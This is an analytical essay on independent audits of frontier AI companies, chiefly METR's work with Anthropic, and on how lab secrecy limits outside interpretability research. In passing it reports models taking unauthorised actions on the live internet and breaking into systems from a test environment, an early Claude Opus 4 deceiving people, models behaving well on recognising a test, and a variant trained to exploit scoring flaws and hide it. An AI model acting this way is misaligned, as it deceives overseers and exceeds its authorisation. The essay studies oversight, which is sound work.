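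Two voluntary standards set out what evaluators and their readers need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes STREAM, a checklist of what a company should publish about its own tests. Its first version covers only benchmark tests of chemical and biological risks. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). A company could follow STREAM without letting in an outside evaluator, or host an evaluation that follows AEF-1 while leaving most of what STREAM lists out of its own reports. METR staff contributed to both standards, so neither is a fully independent measure of METR's own work.

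*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) makes a good case for companies publishing more detail about their tests. Experts of many kinds could then suggest improvements, while a company can let only a few of them into its offices. SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, follows its own expanded version of AEF-1 and has published separate reports on its pre-release tests, including one on GPT-5.5. Without such reports, readers would have only the summary the developer chose to put in its system card.

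The companies are more cautious. Their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", to complement the work of internal teams. On this view, outside assessment is an extra source of expertise and confidence, which a company can decide it doesn't need.

### A scorecard for access

Seven facts about each audit help in comparing them: which version of the model the auditor had, how long the work took, whether the company removed safeguards, whether the auditor saw the raw chain of thought, which non-public documents the auditor read, who could redact or veto the result, and whether the auditor declared any redactions. The table lists these facts for three of METR's projects in 2026. The pilot covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the other two covered only Anthropic.

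| | Pilot, February–March | Review, 20 October | Assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Each company's most capable internal models | None | Internal models, studied through company data |
| Time | 16 February to 16 March | Short ("relatively lightweight") | 11 weeks, about 2.5 full-time staff |
| Safeguards removed | Not stated in the summary | No model access | Not central to the question |
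| Raw chain of thought | Yes | No | Not central to the question |
| Non-public documents | Information on capabilities, internal use, monitoring and pace of progress | Anthropic's internal risk report only | The private risk report, internal metrics and forecasts, plus staff interviews |
| Redaction or veto | Companies could redact their own information, but had no approval over the public report | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part | Anthropic could redact any non-public information |
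| Redactions declared | Only those METR considered highly relevant | Yes: there were none | Yes: most of the most informative evidence |

The pilot gave METR unusual freedom to publish. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish at all. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that in the pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company then approved the non-public facts about it that could appear in the public report. The companies got a draft of the public report a week before publication, but only as a courtesy.

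But until a company approved the use of its information, it could have left the pilot without METR telling anyone. Readers therefore can't know whether any company besides the four that stayed had joined and then left because it disliked what METR was finding.

METR acknowledges other weaknesses. It did not always mark smaller redactions, including some colourful details that supported its main claims. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were hard to defend and not very relevant. METR itself decided which redactions mattered enough to mention, so readers have to trust its judgement that nothing else important was missing.

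For the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on the internal version of a risk report from August. Five days before the review, Anthropic had announced that METR staff would get access similar to an employee's, but METR had already agreed to do the review on older terms. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made small changes in response to its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

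This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't interfere with that review. It is much weaker evidence that the veto is harmless, because outsiders can't count the reviews a company vetoes. Access also doesn't grow steadily from one project to the next. A year earlier, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic had supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts along with other material, so METR could compare what it saw with what the public would see.

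In the November assessment, a much bigger project, METR tried to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) dates the work from 12 August to 29 October, with about 15 staff interviews. The assessment took around 27 person-weeks. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reprints METR's description of its access, which includes figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model.

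All of this is far beyond what any outsider could get from Anthropic's publications.

### Errors that only an insider could find

The best argument for this kind of auditing is that it has already caught things the public probably would have missed.

In a risk report dated February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) reviewed this part of the report, with some non-public material, and concluded in May that the evidence didn't adequately support Anthropic's claim. The survey was too small, its questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and its argument left out the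 possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own tests of the model and there had been no public reports since the release of Opus 4.6 automating any key field of research. Some of this evidence depended on people having used the model for a while, so METR could not have had it before the release. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

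METR published both its original review and an updated one, which anticipated the changes Anthropic planned to make to its report. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before the company responded. If METR had published only the update, Anthropic's reasoning would have looked better than it was when the company first relied on it.

The August risk report shows why it matters who sees the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a factor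 of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning sign. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. The public wording wasn't false, but someone who read only that version would not have known how close the judgment was, and testing Claude through an API would not have revealed it.

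Deep access also let METR use facts about architecture that the companies don't publish. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR established during the pilot that none of the four companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. Both points matter to anyone who hopes to catch misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. METR says this depth of access let it put an upper bound on the overall risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

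This is a gain over the period when companies published more. OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's architecture in detail but reported no outside testing of the model. In 2026 an outside group could ask four competing companies such questions and publish a joint answer.

### What readers have to take on trust

The loss became clearest in November, when METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from which METR estimates a speed-up factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Different analysis choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. From these numbers alone, a reader could reasonably believe that progress had barely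 accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled.

METR had more evidence to work with. It states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is much better than redacting without notice, because readers at least know that METR's confidence rests partly on unpublished evidence.

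METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were quite uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty, because other experts can't examine the same data and challenge its interpretation.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained why this is a problem six weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" AI companies' safety claims, because the claims are too vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She says outside investigators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competitors could then copy safety methods that work, scientists outside the industry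 could join the debate, and everyone could judge whether the evaluators were any good. If evaluators published only verdicts, a company could choose a friendly evaluator and few people would notice.

Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. Her example of a good result is METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face. METR didn't release its prompts or code, but she thought a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. In November, METR could not give readers enough to do that.

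How much this matters depends on what auditors are asked to do. They can check whether a company followed its own rules using secret evidence, as long as the rules are clear. Deciding whether a new kind of system is dangerous is much closer to research, where researchers find each other's mistakes. Cotra is probably right that most important questions about frontier models are still of this second kind. Deep access has been worth having anyway, as the errors in the February report show, but a secret audit can't replace public evidence when experts disagree about what the evidence means.

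Anthropic's case for secrecy has some merit. It says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors and that some, such as facts about compute and training, is commercially sensitive. It wants to let evaluators understand its systems almost as well as it does, and have them share evidence and conclusions with everyone else. METR's finding strengthens the argument for some redactions, because if AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed account of how could help other companies do the same. But Anthropic decides what to redact, and the same redactions protect its lead over those companies. Outsiders can't tell how much was removed for safety and how much to protect that lead.

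Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but thinks they were worth accepting if the alternative was no report. He also endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. That would put the evidence in front of people the company didn't choose, though they would still need experts to interpret it. More simply, Anthropic could show the redacted material to a second evaluator, which could publish whether it agreed with METR. This would show whether METR's reading was unusual without giving competitors new details.

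Even inside METR, few people may be able to check such work. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a code name. This is sensible protection against leaks, but it also keeps the evidence from colleagues who might spot a mistake.

### Who gets in

METR's public list of model evaluations contains 15 reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR labels 12 of them as partnerships with the developer, and all 12 cover models from OpenAI, Anthropic or both. METR produced the other three without any company's involvement. Those three cover open-weight Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

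On this list, METR never evaluated a closed American model without the developer's cooperation. That doesn't prove it needed permission, because it could have bought API access to Google's Gemini, and its choice of models also reflects how many staff it had. The list includes no separate report on a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although METR had access to Google's and Meta's internal models through the pilot.

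An evaluator can test an open-weight model without anyone's agreement. But the weights don't include the developer's internal tests, incident records or plans, and such information was the most valuable part of METR's access to Anthropic. An ideal audit would have both the weights and the internal information, but none of the projects in the scorecard included downloadable weights.

Government evaluators can get access that ordinary customers can't. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off and gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the model then took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Claude models without these safeguards had also got into real computer systems from another evaluator's misconfigured test environment. Some risks can only be measured with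 safeguards off, but evaluators who switch them off need much stronger containment than those who use the public product.

Security also gives companies a reason to limit the number of evaluators. If a company shares an unreleased model with 20 evaluators, an attacker only needs to breach the least secure one. Attackers stole one of METR's keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public infrastructure, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

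OpenAI has given Apollo Research, a private London evaluator that specialises in tests for deception, different levels of access. When Apollo tested o1 in 2024, it could not read the model's hidden chain of thought. The following year, when it worked with OpenAI on training o3 and o4-mini not to scheme, its researchers could read the raw reasoning. This let them see cases in which a model behaved well because it had recognised the test, which its final answers alone would not have revealed. Anthropic also gave Apollo an early version of Claude Opus 4, which Apollo advised against deploying because it deceived people so often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem in the version it released. Publishing Apollo's warning without naming the version would have been misleading.

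Evaluators without company ties can test closed models only through the public product, and without a safe harbour they can lose that access. They are free to publish whatever they find, but they often can't learn enough to challenge an evaluator with inside access.

### Paying for independence

In October 2026, six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company can't veto their conclusions, but it can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The EconoTimes article also cites Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Even outside experts could not repeat the November assessment.

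Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets this standard fairly well. Although it accepts free model use, it takes no payment for its evaluations, and donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026.

The consulting company Accenture will also place evaluators inside Anthropic, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents Accenture's experience of deploying AI for businesses and governments as an advantage. But Accenture makes money from those deployments, so it could lose revenue if it concludes that a leading model is unsafe to deploy. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they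 should report it, and no settled way of funding them.

A proposal in Tech Policy Press calls for the frontier companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, because donations are unpredictable and too small. Evaluators would then not depend on fees from the companies they assess. However, a fund wouldn't solve the problem METR described after its pilot. METR charged nothing, but it needed the four companies to give it access again, and it says this affected how it designed the project and which redactions it contested.

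## Testing what independent interpretability research lost

Interpretability researchers study how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour. They depend on companies' cooperation even more than auditors do, because auditors can learn something from a model's answers alone, while most interpretability methods require access to its internals.

Engineers design the training procedure, but not the steps the trained model takes to answer a question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it.

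The gap matters for safety because a model that behaved well only during tests could pass any test of its outputs, though its activations might still show the difference. Barez and colleagues aren't sure that current methods are good enough to catch the failures that ordinary testing misses. So outsiders have lost the chance to use these imperfect tools on the best models and to measure how well the tools work.

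### The main methods

Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might rely on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. It would answer "Austin" either way, so its output can't show which method it used.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. For example, a researcher might run the model on many sentences, some about Texas and some not, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe works on new sentences, that layer contains information about Texas, though the model may not be using it.

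Sparse autoencoders look for concepts that nobody specified in advance. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite each list of activations, $h$, as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}h + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{dec}f + b_{dec}$$

In the basic version, training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$. The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activations $h$, and the second pushes most features $f_i$ to zero. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "Texas".

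Activation patching tests what causes an answer. The researcher runs the model on the Dallas prompt and again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", then copies activations from the Oakland run into the Dallas run at one place. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, that place probably carries the information about the state. Steering is a simpler method in which the researcher adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha v$, to strengthen or weaken a concept.

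Circuit tracing, a more ambitious method, finds the features active on a prompt, calculates how strongly each one affects later ones, and graphs these effects from the prompt to the answer. Other researchers study training itself, asking which examples a model learned something from, or when an ability first appeared. Some of these methods need gradients, which measure how much a small change in one number would change the output.

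| Method | Activations | Gradients | Weights | Training data | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Read | No | No | No | No |
| Sparse autoencoder | Read, over a lot of text | No | No | No | No |
| Activation patching | Read and change | No | No | No | No |
| Steering | Read and change | No | No | No | No |
| Circuit tracing | Read and change | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Tracing behaviour to training examples | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Yes | Sometimes |
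| Dating when an ability formed | Read | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |

A "No" under weights means a researcher could work through a host that runs the model and returns its activations. Most people instead download the weights, which let them compute activations and gradients themselves.

An ordinary API supports none of these methods. Some APIs return token probabilities, but these come from the end of the computation, and researchers need access to the intermediate layers to train probes or patch activations. A fine-tuning service changes the weights without showing them. Even a raw chain of thought is text that the model wrote, and it may not accurately describe the computation that produced it.

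*Modelpedia* (2026) catalogues 1,026 findings about models, which an AI system extracted from two years of papers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most of the findings that came from changing something inside a model concern open models. But most findings about open models were also only correlations, so researchers often don't intervene even when they could.

### How far the field works from the frontier

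To measure the loss, someone could sample interpretability papers and compare the models in them with the best ones of the time:

1. Draw a random sample of papers for each year from a fixed source, and note whether any author works at a frontier lab.
2. Record every model whose internals the paper studies, and look up the most capable one on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).
3. Subtract its score from that of the best model available when the paper first appeared.
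4. Repeat the subtraction with the best open-weight model of that date, to see how much of the gap an outsider could have avoided.

The sampling rule must be chosen carefully. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, includes circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and steering but excludes black-box methods. That is reasonable for a review, but a sample selected the same way will contain almost no outside work on closed models, regardless of what outsiders wanted to study.

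The best published count of which models interpretability papers study predates most of today's models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) took 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models from one survey's references and looked up the largest model in each. They measured capability by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25%. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% studied no model that scored above 40%. A small group studied models that scored at least 70%, so much more capable models were available. The count excludes papers that experimented only on closed models, and one survey's references may not represent the field.

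No published count seems to separate lab authors from outsiders or to use the ECI. The table below shows the calculation for three studies, using Epoch AI's scores and the best models released before the month each study appeared. The sample is tiny and hand-picked, so it illustrates the method but can't establish a trend.

| Study | Model studied | Best open-weight model | Best model | Gap to best |
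|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's circuit tracing, March 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 127.4 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | o1, 142.7 | 15.2 |
| MIB, April 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, 115.4 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 144.6 | 29.3 |
| Pando, April 2026 | Gemma 2 2B, at most 119.5 | Kimi K2.5, 148.2 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | At least 39.0 |

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark for interpretability methods, and Llama 3.1 8B is the largest of the four models it covers. *Pando* (2026) tests whether these methods can recover a model's decision rule when the model gives no explanation. Gemma 2 2B has no ECI score, so its entry is based on the assumption that it is no better than the 9-billion-parameter version. The ECI scores are also uncertain, with a 90% interval for Llama 3.1 8B that is 17 points wide.

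Even so, the gaps are large. Llama 3.1 8B scores about 11 points below the original GPT-4, which was two years old when MIB appeared. Pando's gap is at least 39 points, far above the average of about 22 that Gringras and Salahshoor found for applied papers in April 2026.

In both outside studies, most of the gap is between the model they used and the best one they could have downloaded. For MIB, this accounts for 24 of the 29 points. A small model can also be the right choice. Pando trained 720 versions of Gemma to follow known decision rules, which would have been extremely expensive with a frontier model. It used Gemma because it was fast and the open tools already supported it.

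Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 12 points lower than DeepSeek-R1. Anthropic's study therefore stood out for its tools and for examining a commercial product, and hardly for the model's ability.

### Circuit tracing in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small production model at the time. The researchers trained a replacement model, in which 30 million features replace the neurons that process information at each position in the text. For each prompt, they kept the original model's attention patterns, which move information between positions, and added a correction wherever the replacement's numbers differed from the original's. They then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another, dropped the weak links, and grouped related features by hand.

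For the Dallas prompt, the graph shows one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin, so Claude apparently uses both.

This graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated California ones in their place, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

More surprisingly, the researchers found that Claude planned rhymes ahead when it wrote a couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They found planned words like this in about half of the poems they examined.

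Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples are successes. They warn that the method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so finding nothing would be only weak evidence that a model is safe.

Outsiders can check some of this:

| Finding | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
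| Claude answers "Austin" | Yes, for as long as Anthropic offers the model |
| Texas features are active along the way | Partly. Anthropic published interactive graphs, but outsiders can't make one for a new prompt |
| Swapping in California features produces "Sacramento" | No |
| The method works on about a quarter of prompts | No |
| Other models also go through Texas | Yes, in open-weight models |

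The loss in the fourth row is probably the most serious. An outsider with access could pick prompts without knowing in advance which ones work, draw the graphs, and count how often the interventions confirm them. This would measure how reliable the method is, which good examples can't do, however many there are.

Outsiders also can't examine a variant that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in training, and to hide that it did so. Features representing those flaws were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, even when the flaws were irrelevant. Independent safety researchers would most like to repeat this kind of result, but the variant was never a public product.

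### What open tools reproduced

Two months after the study, Anthropic released code that applies the method to open-weight models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work with Decode Research, according to *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025). Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts a version that people can use without running a model themselves.

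That August, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode compared their results. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that many of the original findings were replicated. Gemma 2 2B, a far weaker model than Claude, also activates Texas features before it answers "Austin", and it has the same kind of shortcut. Users had already made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

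EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own implementations, which makes the agreement more convincing than if everyone had run Anthropic's code. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a task that other researchers had already explained, in which GPT-2 has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The graph contained features that promoted larger numbers, but also one that promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

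The comparison also exposed a weakness in the method. Other work suggests that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry. The graphs instead show a lookup table, with separate features for different combinations of inputs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues think the replacement model can break up such geometric structures even when it gives the right outputs. Researchers learned this from open models, and it is a reason to read the published graphs of Claude more carefully.

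These replications show that the method finds similar things in other models, but they don't test whether the account of Claude is correct. The models were also small, with 4 billion parameters at most, and their behaviour was often less interesting. For example, researchers can't study how a model plans a couplet if it can't write a decent one.

### What outsiders have to work with

Outsiders have much better models now than they did in 2025. Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web, and Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of Amazon's coding tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat it on two other coding tests.

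Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points, since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points. The true gap may be larger, because Epoch AI has some evidence that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the best open-weight models are much closer to the best closed ones than to the models in MIB and Pando.

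Running a trillion-parameter model is the hard part. At 16-bit precision, its parameters take up about two terabytes, so just loading it requires 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The researcher then has to make the experiment work across all 25.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is meant to remove this burden. A researcher writes the experiment on her own computer, and the software converts it into a list of operations, such as "record these activations" or "set these three neurons to 10". NDIF runs the list on an already loaded model and sends back only the results she asked for. Many people can share one copy of the model because nobody's changes to it are permanent. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, running experiments this way saved time for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

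NDIF doesn't host closed models, but its designers encourage companies to offer the same kind of access without giving away the weights. A company would still reveal its model's width, which the leading labs keep secret, because the width equals the length of a list of activations. The company could limit what it reveals by accepting only approved experiments and returning only summary results.

Researchers also share tools that would be expensive to build separately. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia added resources for Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in November 2025, and for Gemma Scope 2 in January 2026 (Neuronpedia, 2026). Llama 3.3 70B has almost exactly the same ECI score as Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gpt-oss-20b scores 9 points higher. By April 2026, Neuronpedia also offered graphs that trace attention, which Anthropic's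 original method did not explain.

Some of the compute-intensive steps may be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ordinary neurons can describe its computation about as compactly as the features of a sparse autoencoder, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly in the neurons. If this holds for large models, a university group could trace circuits without first training a replacement model with millions of features.

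Developers release training data much less often than weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM remain exceptions, and Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, also lists the Marin project. These models are better for studying how training produces a behaviour than Claude would be, even if Anthropic published Claude's weights.

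Acquisitions can also reduce independent expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, the field would lose one of the few outside groups that have built their own version of Anthropic's method.

### Do findings carry over to closed models?

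If Gemma and Claude answer the Dallas question in the same way, outside researchers may not need access to Claude. The two models come from different companies and differ greatly in ability, yet both use the intermediate step and the shortcut. According to Barez and colleagues, one of the field's core hypotheses is that different networks learn similar representations.

However, other evidence suggests that stronger models work differently in some ways. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent the same concept whatever language the prompt is in, and that such features are more common in it than in a smaller, less capable model. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much Claude uses the same features across languages. *MIB* warns that GPT-2, which researchers often study, may use qualitatively different mechanisms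 from larger models.

Architecture may matter more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared three types of circuit in six models, each using one of two attention designs. In standard multi-head attention, each head (a unit that looks up information elsewhere in the text) has its own full set of calculations. In grouped-query attention, several heads share some of these calculations to save computation. Circuits in the grouped-query models were concentrated in one or two heads, and removing those heads cleanly broke the behaviour the circuit produced, whereas circuits in the standard models were spread out and much harder to disrupt.

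This partly supports the case for open models, because a small model could be a good stand-in for a large one with the same design. But outsiders don't know which design Claude, GPT or Gemini uses, so they can't tell which open model to choose. Disclosing the architecture would therefore help interpretability research even if the weights stayed secret.

Nobody has published how often findings carry over between open and closed models. The open replications came after the Claude study, so the researchers knew what to look for, and successes are easier to write about than failures. In a better test, outsiders would use open models to predict what a lab will find inside a closed one before the lab looks. The lab could then publish the result of every prediction, right or wrong, without releasing any weights.

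The evidence so far justifies developing methods on open models and treating the mechanisms found there as plausible guesses about closed ones. But questions about individual models are becoming more important. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team has largely shifted from trying to understand neural networks completely to monitoring the company's own models and investigating their misbehaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, so people who read only its text will miss more of that reasoning.

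The team has already used this work to investigate cybersecurity incidents involving Claude. Such investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted. Researchers can't learn that about Claude from Kimi's activations, however capable Kimi becomes.

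## Separating the effect of secrecy from other causes

Outsiders can't study Claude's activations because Anthropic doesn't share them, so secrecy clearly caused that loss. Other losses are harder to attribute. A university that doesn't rebuild a frontier model may lack the training recipe, the money, or both. The effect of secrecy is the difference between what outsiders did and what they would have done if the labs had kept publishing as they did in 2017. Nobody can observe what would have happened, but researchers can look for close approximations.

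### Three comparisons

One way is to compare outside research before and after a lab changes its policy:

$$\text{effect} = (L_{after} - L_{before}) - (C_{after} - C_{before})$$

Here $L$ is the amount of research on the lab's models, and $C$ is the amount in a comparison group that the policy didn't affect. Subtracting the change in $C$ removes trends that both groups share, such as the growth of the field.

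*Position* (2025), which argues that frontier labs should have to release small "analog" models, treats Meta's release of LLaMA in 2023 as a natural experiment. It counts more than 60 peer-reviewed studies that used LLaMA's derivatives for safety work. The count is hard to interpret without a comparison group, because some of those teams would probably have used another open model if LLaMA had not existed.

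*Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) used a comparison group. It tracked weekly GitHub contributions by about 6,400 language-model researchers and about 4,800 people who worked on popular projects outside AI. After the LLaMA release, the researchers' activity rose by 40–140% relative to the other group, depending on the method and time window.

Habibi warns against a strong causal reading. The researchers' activity was already growing faster before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after it. The increase was smaller but still significant when Habibi looked only at the days before GPT-4. The comparison group worked outside AI, so subtracting its trend can't remove the effect of the general excitement about language models in early 2023.

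Researchers can instead compare work on open and closed models in the same year, but labs choose which models to open. Among 86 models in Habibi's data, developers were 10–11 percentage points less likely to open a model for each 10 points by which it beat the best open model on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. Open models therefore tend to be weaker, and a simple comparison can't separate the effect of openness from that of quality.

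Researchers also choose models for reasons other than openness. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) identified 157,446 papers that used language models. Among papers from early 2026 that used only one family of models, 44% used an open-weight family. After adjusting for date and field, researchers at Chinese institutions used Chinese open models in 37.1% of such papers, compared with 9.2% for researchers with no visible link to China. But those at Chinese institutions used other open models slightly less, at 15.0% compared with 18.5%. If openness had attracted them, they should have used more of those models too.

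Software engineering researchers moved toward closed models. *Empirical and Sustainability Aspects of Software Engineering Research* (2025) covers language-model papers from one leading conference. The open model CodeBERT appeared in 34% of those papers in 2023 and 13% in 2025, when half used the closed model GPT-4. Many researchers evidently accept a closed model if it works better or is easier to use.

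A third approach, which keeps the team's skill constant, is to have one team record its answer to a question using public information, then answer again after seeing the private evidence. Apollo's tests of o1 and o3 came close to this, but the model changed along with Apollo's access. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was close to the one it got from benchmark data alone, though Anthropic redacted much of the other evidence. Even a test without these problems would only measure how much access helps one team, and would miss whatever hundreds of other researchers might have noticed.

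### Meta before and after Llama 4

Meta looks like a good case for a before-and-after comparison because it changed its policy twice. It stopped releasing its flagship model's weights in April 2026, with Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) then announced an open-weight version with 816 billion parameters, which Meta released on 15 October.

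Dunivin's data run to June 2026, so they cover the period before the reversal. Mistral, which also built its reputation on open weights, can serve as a comparison. These are the shares of papers that used at least two model families:

| Model family | 2024 | January–June 2026 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 58.7% | 41.3% | −17.4 | −30% |
| Mistral | 20.6% | 12.1% | −8.5 | −41% |

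The difference between their changes in percentage points suggests that Llama lost about 9 points more than it would have if it had followed Mistral, but in relative terms Llama did better than Mistral. The result therefore depends on an arbitrary choice between the two measures. Mistral is also an imperfect comparison because it had moved to a closed flagship model by 2025.

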